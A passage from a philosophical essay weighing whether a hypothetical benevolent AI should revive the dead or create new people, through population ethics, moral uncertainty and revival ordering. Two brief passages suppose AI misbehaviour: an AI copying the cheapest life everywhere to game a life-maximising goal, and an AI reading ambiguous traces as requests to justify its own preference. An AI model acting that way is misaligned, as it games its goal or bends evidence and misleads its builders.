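where *G* rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. Someone who doesn't yet exist starts from zero, where each unit counts most. Ten good years therefore do more good in a new life than at the end of a life that has already gone well.

Lewis gives the example of a treatment that lets one person live for 700 years. Without it, ten people could live for 70 years each, one after another. He imagines the ten meeting beforehand, not knowing which of them they will be. They can choose 70 years each, or a one-in-ten chance of 700 years and a nine-in-ten chance of no life at all. Both options average 70 years per person, so anyone who dislikes risk would choose the first.

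But the nine losers would never exist, so they could not regret losing. Lewis suggests that a guardian angel who cared only about a possible person would still want her to have a good life rather than none. That may be so, but it is easier to see what an angel would protect in Edith's case, because she had a life and plans that death cut short.

A critic can also ask why anyone should live for seventy years. If welfare does more good in new lives, two people with forty years each are better than one with eighty, and billions of people with microseconds each are better still. Lewis replies that childhood is partly preparation for what people can do when they are older, such as fall in love, raise children and appreciate art. He also thinks that later decades add less than earlier ones, because people do what matters most to them first. He concludes that the best lifespan may be shorter than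 the present one, and suggests that governments might promote smoking, alcohol and fatty foods. Some readers will take these conclusions as evidence against his premises.

Lewis's point about childhood slightly favours reviving the dead, because Edith has already grown up, while a new child would spend almost a fifth of her hundred years growing up. An AI that could make new people as adults would remove this advantage. Lewis also admits that without diminishing returns, the best lifespan might be far longer.

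The argument applies only to people whose lives were already worth living, which leaves out many of the dead. Suppose that a good year counts triple while it makes up for past misery, fully from there until the lifetime total reaches 100, and half after that. Edith had 52 good years. Eighty more would take her to 132, and since the last 32 count half, the eighty years add 64. A slave whose life contained far more pain than pleasure might have a total of −80. Eighty good years would bring him up to zero, and because each counts triple, they add 240. The table gives the results for 1,000 units, in weighted good years.

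| View | Reviving 100 people, if they are the originals | Reviving 100 people, if they are new | Creating 200 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total view | 8,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| New people's years count for a fifth | 8,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Strict person-affecting view | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority to the worse off, reviving people like Edith | 6,400 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Priority to the worse off, reviving people like the slave | 24,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

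Giving priority to the worse off can therefore favour revival, but only for people who had terrible lives, and only if they are the ones who wake. If the man who wakes is a new person, the slave's life remains as bad as it was, and the new man may have fewer than eighty good years because he remembers that life. Oddly, the view also ranks a new woman who resembles Edith above Edith herself, because the new woman hasn't yet had any good years.

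### Do people who have already lived come first?

*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) compares extending lives with creating new people, setting aside any difference in the resources required. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years each, and then another five billion do the same. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year is equally good, so the total view ranks the outcomes equally. Many people nevertheless prefer the longer lives, and Arrhenius examines two theories that would explain why.

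One theory subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from the value of every life, so fewer, longer lives mean fewer subtractions. If the critical level is *k* good years, creating 200 people in the earlier example is worth 200 × (100 − *k*). Reviving the originals still adds 8,000, because it adds years to old lives without starting new ones. Revival is therefore better if *k* is above 60. But a critical level that high also implies that Edith's first life, which had fifty-two good years, made the world worse.

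Arrhenius's main objection is that the theory can rank adding people in torment above adding people with good lives. With a critical level of 60, adding one person whose life comes to −100 counts as −160, while adding a thousand people with fifty good years each counts as −10,000. The theory also provides no support for revival if revived people are new, since the same amount is then subtracted for each of them.

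According to the other theory, an outcome is worse in one respect if someone in it is worse off than she could have been. If the AI leaves Edith dead when it could have restored her, she has less welfare over her whole life than she could have had. A woman the AI never creates isn't worse off, because someone who never exists can't be. The theory therefore supports revival, but again only if the person who wakes is Edith.

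Lewis objects that this theory has strange implications when a benefit could be distributed in several ways. Suppose a woman has a welfare of 10 and would have 11 if she had triplets. One triplet would have 10 and the other two would have 1 each, for a total of 23. If only the eldest could be the lucky one, the theory supports having them. But if any of the three could have been, the other two are each 9 worse off than they might have been, and subtracting this 18 from the total leaves 5. Having no children scores 9, the woman's 10 minus the 1 she misses out on. The theory therefore implies that she should stay childless, just because a different triplet could have been lucky.

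Strict person-affecting views can also rank futures in a circle, as Lewis shows with cases like this one. In the first of three futures, Ann has a welfare of 2 and Ben has 1. In the second, Ben has 2 and Cal has 1. In the third, Cal has 2 and Ann has 1. If we compare two futures only by what happens to the person in both, the second is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third. A defender could avoid the circle by counting only people who have already lived. Edith would then count in every comparison, and Ann, Ben and Cal in none. But later generations wouldn't count either, so on this view leaving them a poisoned planet wouldn't be wrong.

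Arrhenius rejects both theories. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) still thought a fully compelling justification for preferring longer lives was hard to find, and proposed a new account that covers individual people, animals and humanity as a whole.

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated the same problem in a discussion also called *Life Extension versus Replacement*. One of them proposed averaging welfare over everyone who has ever existed, counting the dead as zero. If ten people have a welfare of 50 and ten others are dead, the average is 25. Reviving one of the dead at 50 raises it to 27.5, while creating two new people at 50 raises it to about 27.3. Revival would then be slightly better even if reviving one person took as many resources as creating two, provided that it restored the original person. But another user pointed out that the existence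 of a happy stranger on a distant planet could lower the average without making anyone worse off. The first user agreed that this was a solid criticism.

### Attachment and unfinished lives

Turchin answers the replacement objection by pointing out that societies look after disabled and terminally ill people, although it would be much cheaper to create embryos and pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children. He thinks one reason is that people have strong bonds with parents, spouses, children and friends who are already alive.

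The comparison shows that hardly anyone applies the total view to hospital patients. A supporter of the total view could reply that replacing patients would terrify everyone who might fall ill, while the dead have nothing to fear. If revived people are new people, the comparison counts against revival, which then seems to be a way of creating new people that takes unusually many resources.

In *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), Jacob Cannell tries to extend the appeal to attachment beyond close relatives. He observes that people generally value themselves most, then their family, then past contacts and members of their own group, and then people vaguely similar to them. He infers that recreating particular ancestors is better than creating vaguely historical people, which is better than creating people in general. He accepts that a simulation of history would recreate suffering, but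 replies that few people would rather not exist and that limited suffering may matter little beside an afterlife of tremendous joy.

New people could have the joy without the suffering, so this reply shows at most that revival would be better than doing nothing. The ranking supports revival better, because it depends on resemblance, which comes in degrees. Even if the revived woman is a new person, she resembles Edith more than a stranger would. But a description of whom people love doesn't establish how an AI should treat everyone. If its builders all came from one country, an AI that followed their affections would put their ancestors ahead of everybody else's.

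A benevolent AI could instead count attachments as part of the welfare of the people who have them. Edith's daughter might be delighted to have her mother back, or even to know a new woman very like her. This benefit would be real under either assumption, but small compared with a whole life, and most of the dead have nobody left who misses them.

Some users in the *Life Extension versus Replacement* discussion gave a different reason for preferring longer lives. A living person wants to go on living, but a possible person doesn't want anything yet. A sceptic asked them to compare a patient in a coma with a complete computer model of a new brain that nobody has switched on, and suggested that neither currently has any wishes. The sceptic argued that if the patient matters more because he used to want to live, the dead matter more for the same reason, and supporters of life extension should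 want to revive them all. One supporter agreed at first, then decided that somebody with no preferences has no claim on us, alive or dead.

The dead might also have a claim because death interrupted them, whereas a new person has nothing to finish. Edith never finished bringing up her daughter, and a composer may die halfway through a symphony. But Edith's daughter has long since grown up, and a man who died at ninety-eight may have done everything he wanted to do. The composer could probably finish the symphony in a year or two, so the unfinished work doesn't justify giving him another eighty years. If the revived composer is a new person, he might complete the symphony, but the original composer would still have died before finishing it.

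### Does repeating a life add value?

If creating new people yields more good years per unit than reviving the dead, copying a single new person may yield even more. Suppose the AI has designed one happy woman and can run further copies of her for 1 unit each. It could then produce 1,000 identical lives of a hundred years each, for a total of 100,000 good years, five times as many as 200 different people would have.

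*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2017) asks whether such repetition is worth anything. In its thought experiment, Alice, Bob and several others are dying at twenty-one, and there is just enough time to scan their brains and continue their lives on computers. The computers are sealed off from the world and the programs are deterministic. If someone runs Alice's program many times, she lives exactly the same life each time and never learns about the other runs. Kent asks whether repeating her life is as good as giving one life each to the same number of different people.

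Kent distinguishes two doubts about repeating Alice's life. The first, which he calls replication inferiority, is that repeating her life is worth less than running different lives. The second, replication futility, is that repeating it is worth no more than running it once. Kent finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. It also seems unjust to give Alice every life when Bob could have had one.

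Kent warns that an AI with the goal of maximising the number of human lives might find the life that takes the fewest resources to simulate and run copies of it everywhere. If its makers told it that exact copies don't count, it would make tiny changes to each. They would also have to tell it that near-copies count for little, and specify how different two lives must be to count separately. Defining this is uncomfortable because a careless definition could imply that some people alive now matter less because they resemble their neighbours.

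The problem also affects Turchin's simulation, which would run Edith's first fifty-two years again. If repetition adds nothing, only the years after she wakes count in favour of reviving her. But then repeating a night of toothache may add nothing bad either, and that seems much too easy an answer to the charge that the simulation would cause suffering. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, running a mind twice produces twice as much experience, so both the happiness and the pain would count again. Someone who wants to count only the pain has to explain why the repeated happiness doesn't count.

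If variety is valuable, that is a reason to revive the dead rather than create copies of one happy woman, since no two dead people lived the same life. It is a much weaker reason to revive them rather than create new people whom the AI has designed to be different from one another. Two medieval farmers from the same village may have had more in common than two of these new people would.

### When there is enough for both

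Turchin thinks a civilisation with the energy of a star would have enough to revive its dead. Such a civilisation might not have to choose between reviving the dead and creating new people. Suppose its AI has 10<sup>15</sup> units. Reviving all of the roughly 110 billion dead at 10 units each would take 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> units, or 0.11 per cent of the total. The rest would be enough to create almost 200 trillion new people.

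Reviving the dead would take so little of an AI's budget that it might do so even if it were far from sure that it had a duty to. One way to act under moral uncertainty is to divide the budget among moral theories in proportion to how likely each is to be right. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that revival brings back the originals and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance that reviving them is a duty. Together these give a 1 per cent chance of a duty to revive the originals, and 1 per cent of the budget is about nine times what reviving everyone would take.

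A supporter of the total view would say that 0.11 per cent is still a large amount in absolute terms. The same resources could give 220 billion new people a total of 22 trillion good years, while the revived would have 8.8 trillion. Choosing revival therefore loses 13.2 trillion good years, and the size of the overall budget does not reduce that loss.

She might also prefer a different way of handling uncertainty, in which the AI multiplies the value that each theory gives an option by the chance that the theory is right. In the example, a unit buys 8 years of revived life or 20 years of new life. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a year restored to a dead person is worth *m* times as much as a year for a new person, and otherwise they are worth the same. Revival is then better only if

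0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 8*m* > 20, or *m* > 151.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so having more resources doesn't help. But nobody knows how to set *m*, because moral theories have no common unit. On the strict person-affecting view, new people's years count for nothing and *m* is infinite, so even the slightest chance that this view is right would determine the result. Dividing the budget prevents this, but it ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

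Abundance would matter even on the total view if each additional new person added less value than the one before. Kent's doubts about near-copies suggest this could happen, because a very large population might contain very similar people. The AI might then do more good by spending the last 0.11 per cent of the budget on reviving the dead.

The AI might also face many small claims. If it gave 0.11 per cent of its budget to everything that might be a duty, 909 such claims would use up all of it. Dead animals might have a claim too, and there have been vastly more of them than people. Some people might want the AI to build temples, fill a galaxy with art or leave most of the stars untouched. It would have to compare these claims by how plausible they are and how much of the budget they would need. Revival should do fairly well because many of the dead wanted to go on living, but that does not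 automatically entitle it to a share.

An AI that takes unlikely duties seriously must do the same for unlikely prohibitions. Reviving people without their consent might wrong them. If the AI thinks this is more likely than that it has a duty to revive them, its uncertainty is a reason to leave them dead. It could reduce the conflict by reviving only people who would probably have agreed, which would also take fewer resources.

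### Should the dead have a say in the AI's goals?

The AI's builders might try to avoid these disputes by telling it to do whatever people want, or would want if they knew more. They would still have to decide whose wishes count. Turchin suggests asking whether a dead person who refused revival would still refuse if they knew more, but the dead also had wishes about many other things.

If the AI gave every wish equal weight, the dead would easily outvote the living on how the living should marry, worship and bring up their children. Unlike revived people, the dead couldn't hear the arguments and change their minds. But if the AI counted only the wishes of people alive on the day it started, someone who had died the night before would lose all protection for her will and her secrets.

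It seems better to give weight to the dead's wishes about their own lives, remains and private papers, and to treat their wishes about everyone else as advice. People already have more authority over their own medical treatment than over their neighbours'. If Edith wanted to live longer, that would be a reason to revive her, and if she refused revival, that would be a reason not to. If she would have preferred to let a new child have her share, respecting her wishes would favour creating someone new.

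A wish to go on living counts in favour of revival only if the woman who wakes is Edith, because creating a new person would not satisfy that wish.

Most of the dead left no record of their wishes, and guessing at them raises the same problems as hypothetical consent. An AI already inclined towards revival could also interpret surviving traces as a request for it, and use that to justify reviving them. Its builders could reduce this risk by accepting only explicit evidence, such as letters and wills, and having someone other than the AI interpret it.

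Relying on wishes would also favor the dead over new people, so the builders would be taking a side in the dispute they were trying to avoid. An AI that counted only actual wishes would consider what Edith wanted but ignore a woman who may never exist, because that woman has not wanted anything. On the total view, her happiness matters as much as anyone's.

### A duty or a permission?

Calling the AI benevolent doesn't settle whether it must revive anyone. Kind people can usually choose whom to help, and a woman who gives money to one hospital doesn't wrong the patients of another. On the total view, the AI has much less freedom. If it has 1,000 units, and reviving or creating a person takes as many units as in the first example, it would be wrong to revive Edith instead of creating new people.

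If revived people are the originals and particular people's interests come first, the case for a duty to revive them is stronger. A rescuer can normally refuse to save someone if he would lose an arm doing it. A superintelligent AI would have no such excuse, because it would give up nothing of its own by spending 10 units on Edith. If she would have wanted a second life and nobody else needed the resources, refusing her would seem more like leaving a swimmer to drown than like a free choice.

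But the resources may not belong to the AI. If it manages them for the living, it is like a trustee, who may not give away other people's money just because the recipient would benefit. Its duty to Edith would then depend on what the living owe the dead, as in Fyodorov's common task, or on what the living have authorised it to give.

If revived people are new people, the AI could at most be permitted to make them, unless they were somehow the best new people it could make. It would also have to care for them properly. Parents may have a child who can expect eighty good years even if another couple's child could expect a hundred. But parents are choosing for their own family, and it is doubtful that an AI spending everyone's resources has the same freedom.

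Even a duty to all the dead would not tell an AI with only 1,000 units which hundred of them to revive.

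## Who should be revived first?

An AI that could revive everyone would still have to choose an order. At the gradual pace considered earlier, which would keep newcomers from overwhelming the society they joined, the work would take about 135 years. People who came back early could help write the rules for those who came later. Edith's daughter, who is past ninety, might live to see her mother if Edith returned this year, but probably not if Edith returned in twenty years. War or a change of heart might also end the project for good. If the chance of that were 1 per cent each year, someone due in the last year would have only about a 26 per cent chance of coming back.

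Being revived early also has drawbacks. The first people to wake would have the least experienced revivers, and nobody could tell them what to expect.

### How many people have died, and how young?

*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the US-based Population Reference Bureau, estimates that about 117 billion people have been born. Subtracting the 8 billion now alive leaves the 109 billion dead. The bureau starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumes steady growth between a handful of dates, and applies a guessed birth rate to each period. It places about 55 billion births, almost half the total, before the year 1, although hardly any population data exist for that time.

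The total could be wrong by tens of billions. In Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, two methods applied to the same population figures give 93 billion and more than 140 billion. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, put the plausible range at 50 to 150 billion. They also doubt PRB's assumption that prehistoric people lived about ten years on average, since the average in hunter-gatherer societies is over thirty. If they are right, PRB's early birth rate of 80 per 1,000 people a year is probably too high. A population that barely grows and lives thirty years on average needs only about 33 births per 1,000. That rate would cut the births before the year 1 to about 23 billion, and the total to about 85 billion.

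The evidence on child deaths is more consistent. *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) collects death rates from 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical populations, and estimates that about 27 per cent of infants died in their first year and about 47.5 per cent of children died before adulthood. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) applies a child death rate of one half to the 102 billion births before 1850 and concludes that a little over 50 billion children have died. By the same method, about 27 billion people died before their first birthday. *How many old people have ever lived?* (Sánchez-Romero, Ediev and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 5.5 to 9.5 billion people had reached sixty-five by 2010. People who died in infancy therefore outnumber those who reached sixty-five by roughly three to five to one.

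### Whose traces survive?

Turchin expects his simulation to work well for people who died recently, but thinks uncertainty grows exponentially further back in time. He suggests starting it either when writing appeared, around 3000 BC, or as late as the early twentieth century. On PRB's figures, the later date would leave out nearly nine-tenths of everyone ever born. He proposes filling the gaps at random, which might produce a typical mammoth hunter but would not revive any particular one who died.

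Members of the same household also leave unequal traces. Samuel Pepys, a naval official in seventeenth-century London, kept a diary of more than a million words. His maid Jane Birch survives mainly in his descriptions of her, including one of the morning he beat her with a broom until she cried. A reviver would know a great deal about Pepys's jealousies and digestion but would have to guess what Jane thought of him. In 1850 and 1860, United States census-takers listed most enslaved people under their owner's name, recording their age, sex and colour but not their own names.

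People can leave a good record without being rich or literate. Around 1320, a bishop hunting heretics questioned the villagers of Montaillou in the Pyrenees, and some of its shepherds left fuller accounts of their lives than many noblemen did. The poor have appeared more often in other people's records than in their own.

A reviver who started with the easiest cases would therefore tend to bring people back in the order their own societies had ranked them. The advantage of those ranked highest would then grow, because Pepys could describe his friends to the reviver and perhaps pay for their return while Jane's family waited.

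The argument for starting with people who left good records is that a reviver would have less to invent. This supports setting a minimum standard and waiting for better methods to revive anyone below it, but not ranking the people who meet it. If two hundred letters are enough to revive Edith, a man who left two thousand shouldn't go ahead of her for that reason.

### What carries over from hospitals

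Doctors face a similar choice when they have more patients than donor organs or intensive-care beds. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight principles and argue that none is enough alone. They propose a "complete lives system", which favours younger people who have not yet had a full life. It also considers how much each patient would benefit and how many lives doctors can save, and it leaves some choices to chance.

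Some hospitals treat the sickest patients first. Persad and colleagues reject this because it passes over people who are healthier today but may be worse off later. Two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, support it, as *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010) acknowledges. The dispute hardly matters for revival, because the dead can wait if their traces are safe.

Prognosis, the likely result of treatment, corresponds roughly to the quality of the record. Prognosis matters even more for revival than for surgery. A patient whose transplant fails usually dies of the disease he already had, but a failed reconstruction may create a confused and miserable conscious person who would not otherwise have been suffering.

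Lotteries suit revival better than they suit medicine. Persad and colleagues object that a lottery ignores the difference between a patient who would gain forty years and one who would gain four months. This objection is much weaker if a reviver can offer everyone a long life. Lotteries are also hard to corrupt and require little knowledge of the candidates. But a reviver who drew names from archives would give no chance to anyone whose name had been lost. It would be fairer to draw a date and a place, in proportion to the number of births, and then look for someone who lived there at that time. On PRB's figures, almost half the draws would fall before the year 1, and the search would often fail.

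Giving priority to the people who lived the shortest lives applies to revival only if the revived person is the original, because a new person has no earlier life to count. Persad and colleagues rank adolescents above infants because adolescents have received years of care and teaching and have made plans that need a full life. Those reasons are weaker for someone who died seven centuries ago. A girl who died at sixteen in 1300 had learned to work on a farm that is gone, and the parents who taught her are dead. But she may have wanted to go on living, which a newborn could not, so her claim differs from a baby's even if it isn't stronger.

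Choosing people by their usefulness has a bad history. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle favoured parents and churchgoers when sharing out dialysis machines, and critics remarked that the region was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure. Thoreau left a journal of about two million words, so a reviver who ranked people by the size of their records would revive him early. The American Medical Association tells doctors not to consider social worth at all (*Allocating limited health care resources*, 2022). Persad and colleagues allow a narrow exception in emergencies for people whom others need in order to survive, such as vaccine workers. A similar exception wouldn't cover Mozart, but it could let a reviver wake a few people early because they spoke a dead language or wanted to bring up orphaned children, provided there was reason to think they would agree.

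Persad and colleagues don't consider ability to pay a plausible basis for allocating scarce life-saving treatment. The best argument for using it to allocate revivals is that fees could fund additional ones. If a rich man pays for himself and a farmer, and neither would otherwise be revived, the farmer benefits. But when the number of revivals is fixed, paying only lets the rich man take a place that would have gone to someone else.

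Favouring people who asked for revival would respect their wishes, but only people who had heard of the idea could have asked. Persad and colleagues reject first-come, first-served partly because well-off people hear about treatments sooner, and they would hear about revival sooner too. Explicit requests should still count heavily for the first few revivals, because while the method is experimental, it is much better to try it on people who accepted the risk than on people who never agreed to it.

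Ties to the living favour reviving Edith while her daughter is alive. Anyone spending her own money may reasonably choose her own mother. A public agency has less reason to favour people with living relatives, because doing so would put the recently dead first and people without families last. It might make an exception when a relative is about to die, but if that relative could be revived too, the two would only have to wait longer to meet.

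Reviving the worst-treated first would counter the inequality of traces, and it fits the idea that revival could repair historical injustice. But many of the worst-treated left almost nothing to work from, and there are a great many of them. Fabiano and Clare roughly estimate that people have spent nearly a quarter of all human life-years in slavery, though they call any such estimate very uncertain. A reviver would still have to choose among the worst-treated, and ranking their suffering could require the kind of intrusive inquiry that Persad and colleagues find demeaning in medicine.

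### 1,000 places for 10,000 dead

Two hundred years ago, about four in ten children died before five, according to Freethink's *How child mortality fell from 40% to 3.7% in 200 years*. Suppose that of 10,000 dead people, 4,000 died before five, 1,000 grew up and left rich records, and the remaining 5,000 are older children and adults who left less. The reviver can bring back only 1,000 of them.

Suppose a reviver has places for 1,000 of 10,000 dead people. If the reviver ranks them by their records, all the places go to the 1,000 people with rich records. If the reviver puts the shortest lives first, all the places go to young children, and a mother who died at twenty has no chance. An equal lottery gives everyone a one-in-ten chance and would, on average, revive about 100 people with rich records, 400 young children and 500 others.

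The lottery assumes that the reviver can bring back whoever wins. Suppose only 3,000 people left adequate records: the 1,000 with rich records, 500 of the young children and 1,500 of the others. A lottery among these 3,000 would give each a one-in-three chance. The reviver could instead reserve 400 places for young children, to match their share of the dead, and fill the other 600 by lottery from the remaining 2,500.

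| Rule | Rich records (1,000) | Died before five (4,000) | Others (5,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best record first | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest life first | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Equal lottery | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Lottery among those with adequate records | 333 | 167 | 500 |
| The same, with 400 places reserved for young children | 240 | 400 | 360 |

The last row is less fair than it looks. All 400 children would come from the 500 who left adequate records, and most of those 500 probably lived recently and had well-off parents who photographed and wrote about them. The 3,500 children without such records would gain nothing. The reviver could instead reserve some places until better methods could recover more of the children, though the project might end before then.

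Now suppose the reviver can bring back everyone in ten rounds of 1,000 people, but each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last. If the people with the best records are revived first, those in the first round are certain to return, while those in the tenth have only a 39 per cent chance. Drawing the order by lot gives everyone the same 65 per cent chance beforehand, without changing the expected number of revivals.

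These considerations support a mixed rule. While the method is risky, volunteers and a few willing helpers should go first. After that, the reviver should draw lots among everyone whose record meets the minimum, perhaps giving extra chances to people who died young or suffered badly, though nobody has a formula for how many. The American Medical Association asks doctors to use a transparent method when patients' claims are similar, and to explain the policy to those they turn away. A reviver can't explain the policy to the dead, but can publish it before drawing lots.

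### Can "everyone" include babies?

Fyodorov and Turchin both want everyone to return, and infants are the hardest case for that goal. Suppose a girl died in 1300, aged two months. A baby grown from her recovered DNA would be only her genetic twin. For an adult, a reviver could also add memories and character, but the girl had hardly begun to form either.

Turchin's mild standard of likeness allows the loss of a year's memories. The girl who died had only two months of memories to lose, so the new baby would meet the standard. Her sister, born a year later, might come close to meeting it too, but nobody would say that the sister was the dead girl living again. Either infants are the easiest people to revive or, more plausibly, likeness alone isn't enough to revive anyone.

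Most dead infants have left even fewer traces. Parents and priests often didn't record their deaths, and as Our World in Data explains, children's small bones decay faster than adults' do. Revivers might know only that a village of a certain size must have lost dozens of babies. They could make dozens of new babies at random, but it would be false to tell the village's mothers that these were their own children. Infants make up about a quarter of all the dead. If revivers cannot recover them, they should say so instead of making new children and announcing that everyone is back. Saying so wouldn't imply that the babies mattered less than Pepys.

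If reviving infants does become possible, somebody will have to bring them up, so at least some parents should return before them or at the same time. Many parents would ask for their children as soon as they woke. Our World in Data notes that most parents in nineteenth-century Sweden saw at least one child die. It would be cruel to wake a mother and tell her that her son's turn was ninety years away. The reviver could delay her revival until both could return together. The delay would not harm her while she was dead, unless the project stopped before she was revived.

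Under the new-person assumption, a baby made from the dead girl's DNA would be a new person. She would be better off than most newcomers because she would have no memories of someone else's life. But there would be no more reason to make her than to make any other child.

### Murderers and the people they killed

In *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection*, a post to a transhumanist mailing list, BillK (2025) wondered whether evil people should be revived, given that ideas of evil change. Revivers who started with the people who left the best records would face this question almost immediately. A twentieth-century dictator would be revived long before many of the people he killed, because he left speeches, films and official papers, while they left only a name on a list.

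If everyone else is revived, leaving the dictator dead is a severe punishment, though milder than reviving him to torment him. Some people would say he has forfeited his place, but he has had no chance to answer the charges. Doctors treat a wounded murderer and leave his punishment to the courts. A reviver might answer that a society, unlike a hospital, has to live with the man it revives. That is a good reason to supervise him, or to delay his revival until society can supervise him safely, but not to keep him dead after that. If a revived person is a new person, however, leaving the dictator dead punishes nobody, because revival would not bring him back.

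Victims should be revived before the people who wronged them and given time to settle, because they can decide whether they want a meeting only once they are awake. A woman whose husband murdered her can reasonably refuse ever to see him, and she should not have to wake in the same town as him or let him learn where she lives. That doesn't give her the right to forbid his revival, just as a victim of attempted murder can't stop a surgeon from saving her attacker. Other victims might want a meeting, for instance to ask a killer where he buried their son. A dictator might have to wait a century while his victims are revived and settle, but he shouldn't have to wait for those who left no traces, since they can never be revived.

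Changing moral standards make permanent exclusion harder to defend. Pepys probably broke no law when he beat his servant Jane, and a Roman could own slaves without his neighbours thinking less of him. A reviver who relied on past criminal convictions instead of modern standards would exclude people executed for heresy or witchcraft. A future society might consider eating meat an atrocity and refuse to revive most people alive today. It would be fairer to ask what a person could have known was wrong and whether they would do it again, but a reviver often couldn't tell either from the traces. A person's enemies may also have written the record. Many of the stories about Richard III's crimes come from writers who lived under the dynasty that overthrew him.

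Delay is better than exclusion because a reviver can correct it. If new evidence clears a man after fifty years, the reviver can still wake him, provided nobody has destroyed his traces. He won't suffer while he waits, but the delay can reduce his chance of returning. In the ten-round example, moving him from the first round to the last cuts that chance from certainty to 39 per cent. The reviver should therefore delay him only to protect other people, and someone independent should review the decision on fixed dates. Once his victims have settled and are safe from him, he should have the same chance in the next draw as anyone else.
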